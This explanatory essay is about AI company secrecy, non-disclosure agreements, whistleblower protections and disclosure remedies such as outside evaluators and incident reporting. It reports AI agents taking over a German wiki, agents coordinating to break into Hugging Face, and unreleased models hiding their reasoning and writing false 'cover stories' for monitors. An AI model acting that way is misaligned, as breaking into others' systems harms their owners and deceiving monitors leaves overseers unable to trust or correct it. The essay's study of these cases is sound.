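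Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which leaves open whether executives did. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it found out. Nolan wrote in September that staff had known for weeks, and a month later that the company had reportedly known for months.

The harm from the silence depends heavily on when OpenAI learned about the wiki. In July, other OpenAI agents coordinated in a similar way before they broke into Hugging Face. If the company knew about the wiki in June, a public account might have led outsiders, or other teams at OpenAI, to ask where else agents were leaving each other messages. An email to the moderators would also have helped them more than a newspaper story in September. If OpenAI found out in August, nobody inside could have warned anyone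 before the break-in.

### How long the public waited

| What insiders knew | When they knew | When the public learned | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of lying | Autumn 2023, before 17 November (exact date uncertain) | March 2025 in the press, November 2025 under oath | A journalist's book, then a deposition | About 16 months, then about two years |
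| OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign its exit agreement | April 2023 at the latest | 17 May 2024 | Former employees and documents that reached a journalist | At least 13 months |
| OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki | Uncertain, between May and August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers, then Reuters | A few weeks to four months |

The date for the exit agreements comes from Altman's signature on the holding company's papers, but the practice may be older. The press account of the memo comes from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, and an excerpt from the book appeared about seven months before the deposition transcript. People who talked to a journalist therefore informed the public sooner than testimony in a federal lawsuit did, but they were not under oath or cross-examined.

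Officials sometimes learn things earlier than the public. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but wouldn't say when. But Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had refused to answer.

Three cases can't establish a typical delay. The table omits facts that never came out, which makes the waits look too short. But incidents that a company announces the same day are rarely cited in arguments about secrecy, which has the opposite effect. The cases do show that the public can wait more than a year to learn something that dozens of employees know.

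### Whether confidentiality agreements suppress criticism

The most relevant evidence comes from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously. In 2019 and 2020, laws took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines the effect of these laws on Glassdoor reviews. It counts non-disparagement clauses as a kind of NDA because companies often combine the two.

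Reviews might have become harsher in those years for other reasons, so the economists compared the three states with states that hadn't changed their laws, and industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer. For example, if ratings in the three states fell by 0.20 stars where NDAs are common and 0.05 where they are rarer, while ratings in other states fell by 0.03 and 0.02, the gap between industries would be 0.15 stars in the three states and 0.01 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the laws would be the difference between those gaps, 0.14 stars.

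The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports the results of the final version, published in the journal PNAS. The average rating fell by about 6%, enough to move a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3, and most of the drop came from employers that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros".

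Sockin and colleagues found that reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title. This suggests that reviewers were less afraid, whereas the preceding numbers alone could also mean that workplaces got worse. News coverage seems to explain 20 to 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment, so part of the change came from people hearing about NDAs, not just from the legal wording.

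Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, used the same three laws to study the press. After the laws passed, journalists wrote more articles about companies based in those states, and more of the articles were negative or cited employees and anonymous sources. The increase was in coverage of subjects such as lawsuits and crime, while financial news didn't change. One would expect this from laws that freed people to discuss misconduct without changing trade secret protections. The two studies aren't independent, though, because anything else that changed in those three states at the same time could have affected both.

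Both studies make it likely that broad agreements keep some AI employees quiet too, but the effect is probably a different size at AI companies. The laws freed people to talk about unlawful acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A Glassdoor reviewer can also hide among thousands of colleagues, whereas perhaps four people have seen Ruth's test result. Holstead and colleagues found that companies with more employees accounted for the increase in non-financial news, possibly because their sources are harder to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so their staff already had this protection when OpenAI was using its exit agreement, and passing the same law again wouldn't produce another 24% increase.

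There is little direct evidence from AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) interviewed current and former insiders, and its *AI Companies* reports that a large share didn't know about or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions may be more worried than their colleagues. In mid-2026, AIWI was surveying staff at six companies about what stops them from speaking up, using a survey developed with Coventry University. It hasn't published the results yet.

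Case studies of whistleblowers can't show how many other people had the same information and stayed quiet. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) collected cases from 15 industries, and all 30 people in them spoke. The paper concludes that a government programme would work better if it paid and protected people who came forward.

### What secrecy protects

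Some of the criticism an agreement suppresses may be wrong. If Sutskever's memo had leaked in November 2023, the public would have read its accusations almost two years before learning that he hadn't checked them. Altman could have denied them, but Sutskever would not have faced a lawyer's questions about how he knew.

A true figure can also mislead. Suppose that after Ruth leaves, another team discovers that a fault in the test switched off the log in 5 of the 6 runs. Ruth, not knowing this, would still honestly tell a reporter that the number was six. The company would then have to publish details of a confidential test to explain why it thinks the right number is one, or leave the higher number uncorrected.

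Secrecy also protects servers, users' privacy and frank discussion inside the company, including memos that state the worst case bluntly. Fair trials require some restraint in public comment, because jurors should decide a case on evidence that both sides have been able to challenge.

Companies may also respond badly to looser limits on disclosure. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied more than 50,000 US start-ups between 2014 and 2022. After states weakened NDAs in cases of sexual harassment, start-ups hired about 8% fewer women, especially junior women, apparently because founders saw a greater legal risk. The start-ups also promoted more women, and more male managers left. An AI company might similarly respond to a right to disclose by showing its test results to fewer people, though nobody has tested this. But in an early draft of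 *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after states limited NDAs, workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster.

A promise not to criticise a company adds little protection, because NDAs already cover its secrets and defamation law covers damaging falsehoods. The accountability argument against non-disparagement clauses is therefore strong. It is weaker against NDAs, where it depends on who would hear the secret and whether they could judge it.

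### What each remedy would reveal

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which EA Crux Project's *AI Whistleblower Protections* describes. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people have already earned.
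- Create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

These commitments would reveal different things to different people, as would the other remedies that companies and legislators have tried or proposed.

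| Remedy | What comes out | Who learns it | What happens to Ruth's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending bans on criticism | Opinions and facts already public | Everyone | It stays secret |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Specific concerns | The board, and perhaps regulators or outside experts | It reaches them, if she uses the channel |
| Right to publish as a last resort | Confidential information about risks | Everyone | It becomes public if other channels fail |
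| Published whistleblowing policy | The procedure, and perhaps the number of reports | Everyone | It stays secret |
| Outside evaluator | Conclusions, plus the evidence the company clears | Everyone, though the evaluator sees more | It becomes public if the evaluator finds it and the company agrees |
| Mandatory incident reports | Events that meet a legal definition | Usually a regulator | It probably stays secret, because it came from a test |
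| Anonymous account in the press | Whatever sources dare to tell | Everyone | It becomes public, but readers can't check it |

Companies have made the most progress on the first commitment, which OpenAI and Anthropic acted on in 2024. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires meets only part of the second commitment, because it doesn't connect employees with independent experts.

The right to publish as a last resort is the hardest to agree on, because someone has to decide when the other processes have failed. Suppose Ruth reports her figure and the board takes four months to conclude that it is harmless. The directors would say the process worked, but Ruth might disagree. The signatories accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but they wanted employees to stay free to go to the public until one does.

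#### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI in any resulting lawsuit. OpenAI has since updated the policy, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The article also notes that AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers because, the companies say, such laws could expose trade secrets.

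In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy but not other misconduct (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). An anonymous report goes to the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about him. At that point, four of the six major AI companies AIWI tracked had published no full policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

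When a company publishes its reporting policy, employees can see where to raise concerns and outsiders can criticise the procedure, but the policy doesn't reveal any incidents. AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what they do about them and what happens to the people who made them. The number of reports would still be hard to interpret, because a company that receives two a year may have few problems or employees who don't trust the reporting channel.

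Staff have some reason to distrust internal reporting. AIWI cites SEC figures suggesting that about 75% of successful whistleblowers first reported inside their companies, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Part of the explanation is that managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about. AIWI also reviewed six named AI whistleblowers and found that they had tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed in every case. But publicly named whistleblowers are probably more successful than most.

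#### Outside evaluators

Letting an evaluator see a company's secrets and publish its conclusions is an attractive compromise between secrecy and disclosure. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what this arrangement can produce when a company cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

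Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explains in the report that it wanted to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, and they learn much more than they would from an insider who says only "I can't comment".

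The redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty also weakens the case for leaks, because a single leaked chart could have misled people badly.

METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)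 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who published the private estimate in August would have breached an ordinary NDA. METR's account appeared about three months later.

Evaluators depend on companies for access, so they might hesitate to criticise them harshly. But METR (2026) said in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR access in August. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR only six days of access, and it didn't have to give any.

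#### Mandatory incident reports

A legal duty to report incidents applies whether or not an employee is willing to speak up or the company wants to disclose them. Under the EU's AI Act, according to Nolan, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events.

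A reporting duty works only if the law defines an incident clearly. OpenAI argued that what happened on the wiki resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting it. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. A report to the AI Office doesn't automatically reach the public, or the volunteers whose website the agents have taken over. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to tell the affected people directly and to publish a short summary once attackers can no longer exploit the details.

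#### Anonymous accounts

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports on debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

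Some of this was already public. Evan Hubinger had written under his own name in September that development was becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. The claims about internal tests were more specific, and an employee who made them openly would probably have breached an NDA. Without anonymous sources, the public might not have learned of them until a lawsuit or an evaluator's report.

Readers can't tell how much support each claim has. Two dozen people may have described the debate, but perhaps only two had seen a model hide its reasoning. Mills calls her sources "familiar with the internal debates", and some of those she quotes on whether to keep training new models worked outside the companies. Some sources thought the problem was fixable and others wanted to stop training new models, but the headline was more definite, calling the models "too powerful to ever release".

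In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied the claims about the tests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. These replies are consistent with the sources' accounts, but companies often decline to discuss unreleased products even when a story is wrong.

Anonymity also protects some sources much better than others. An employee who says that colleagues are worried could be any of hundreds of people, but the details readers would need to check Ruth's story would also identify her.
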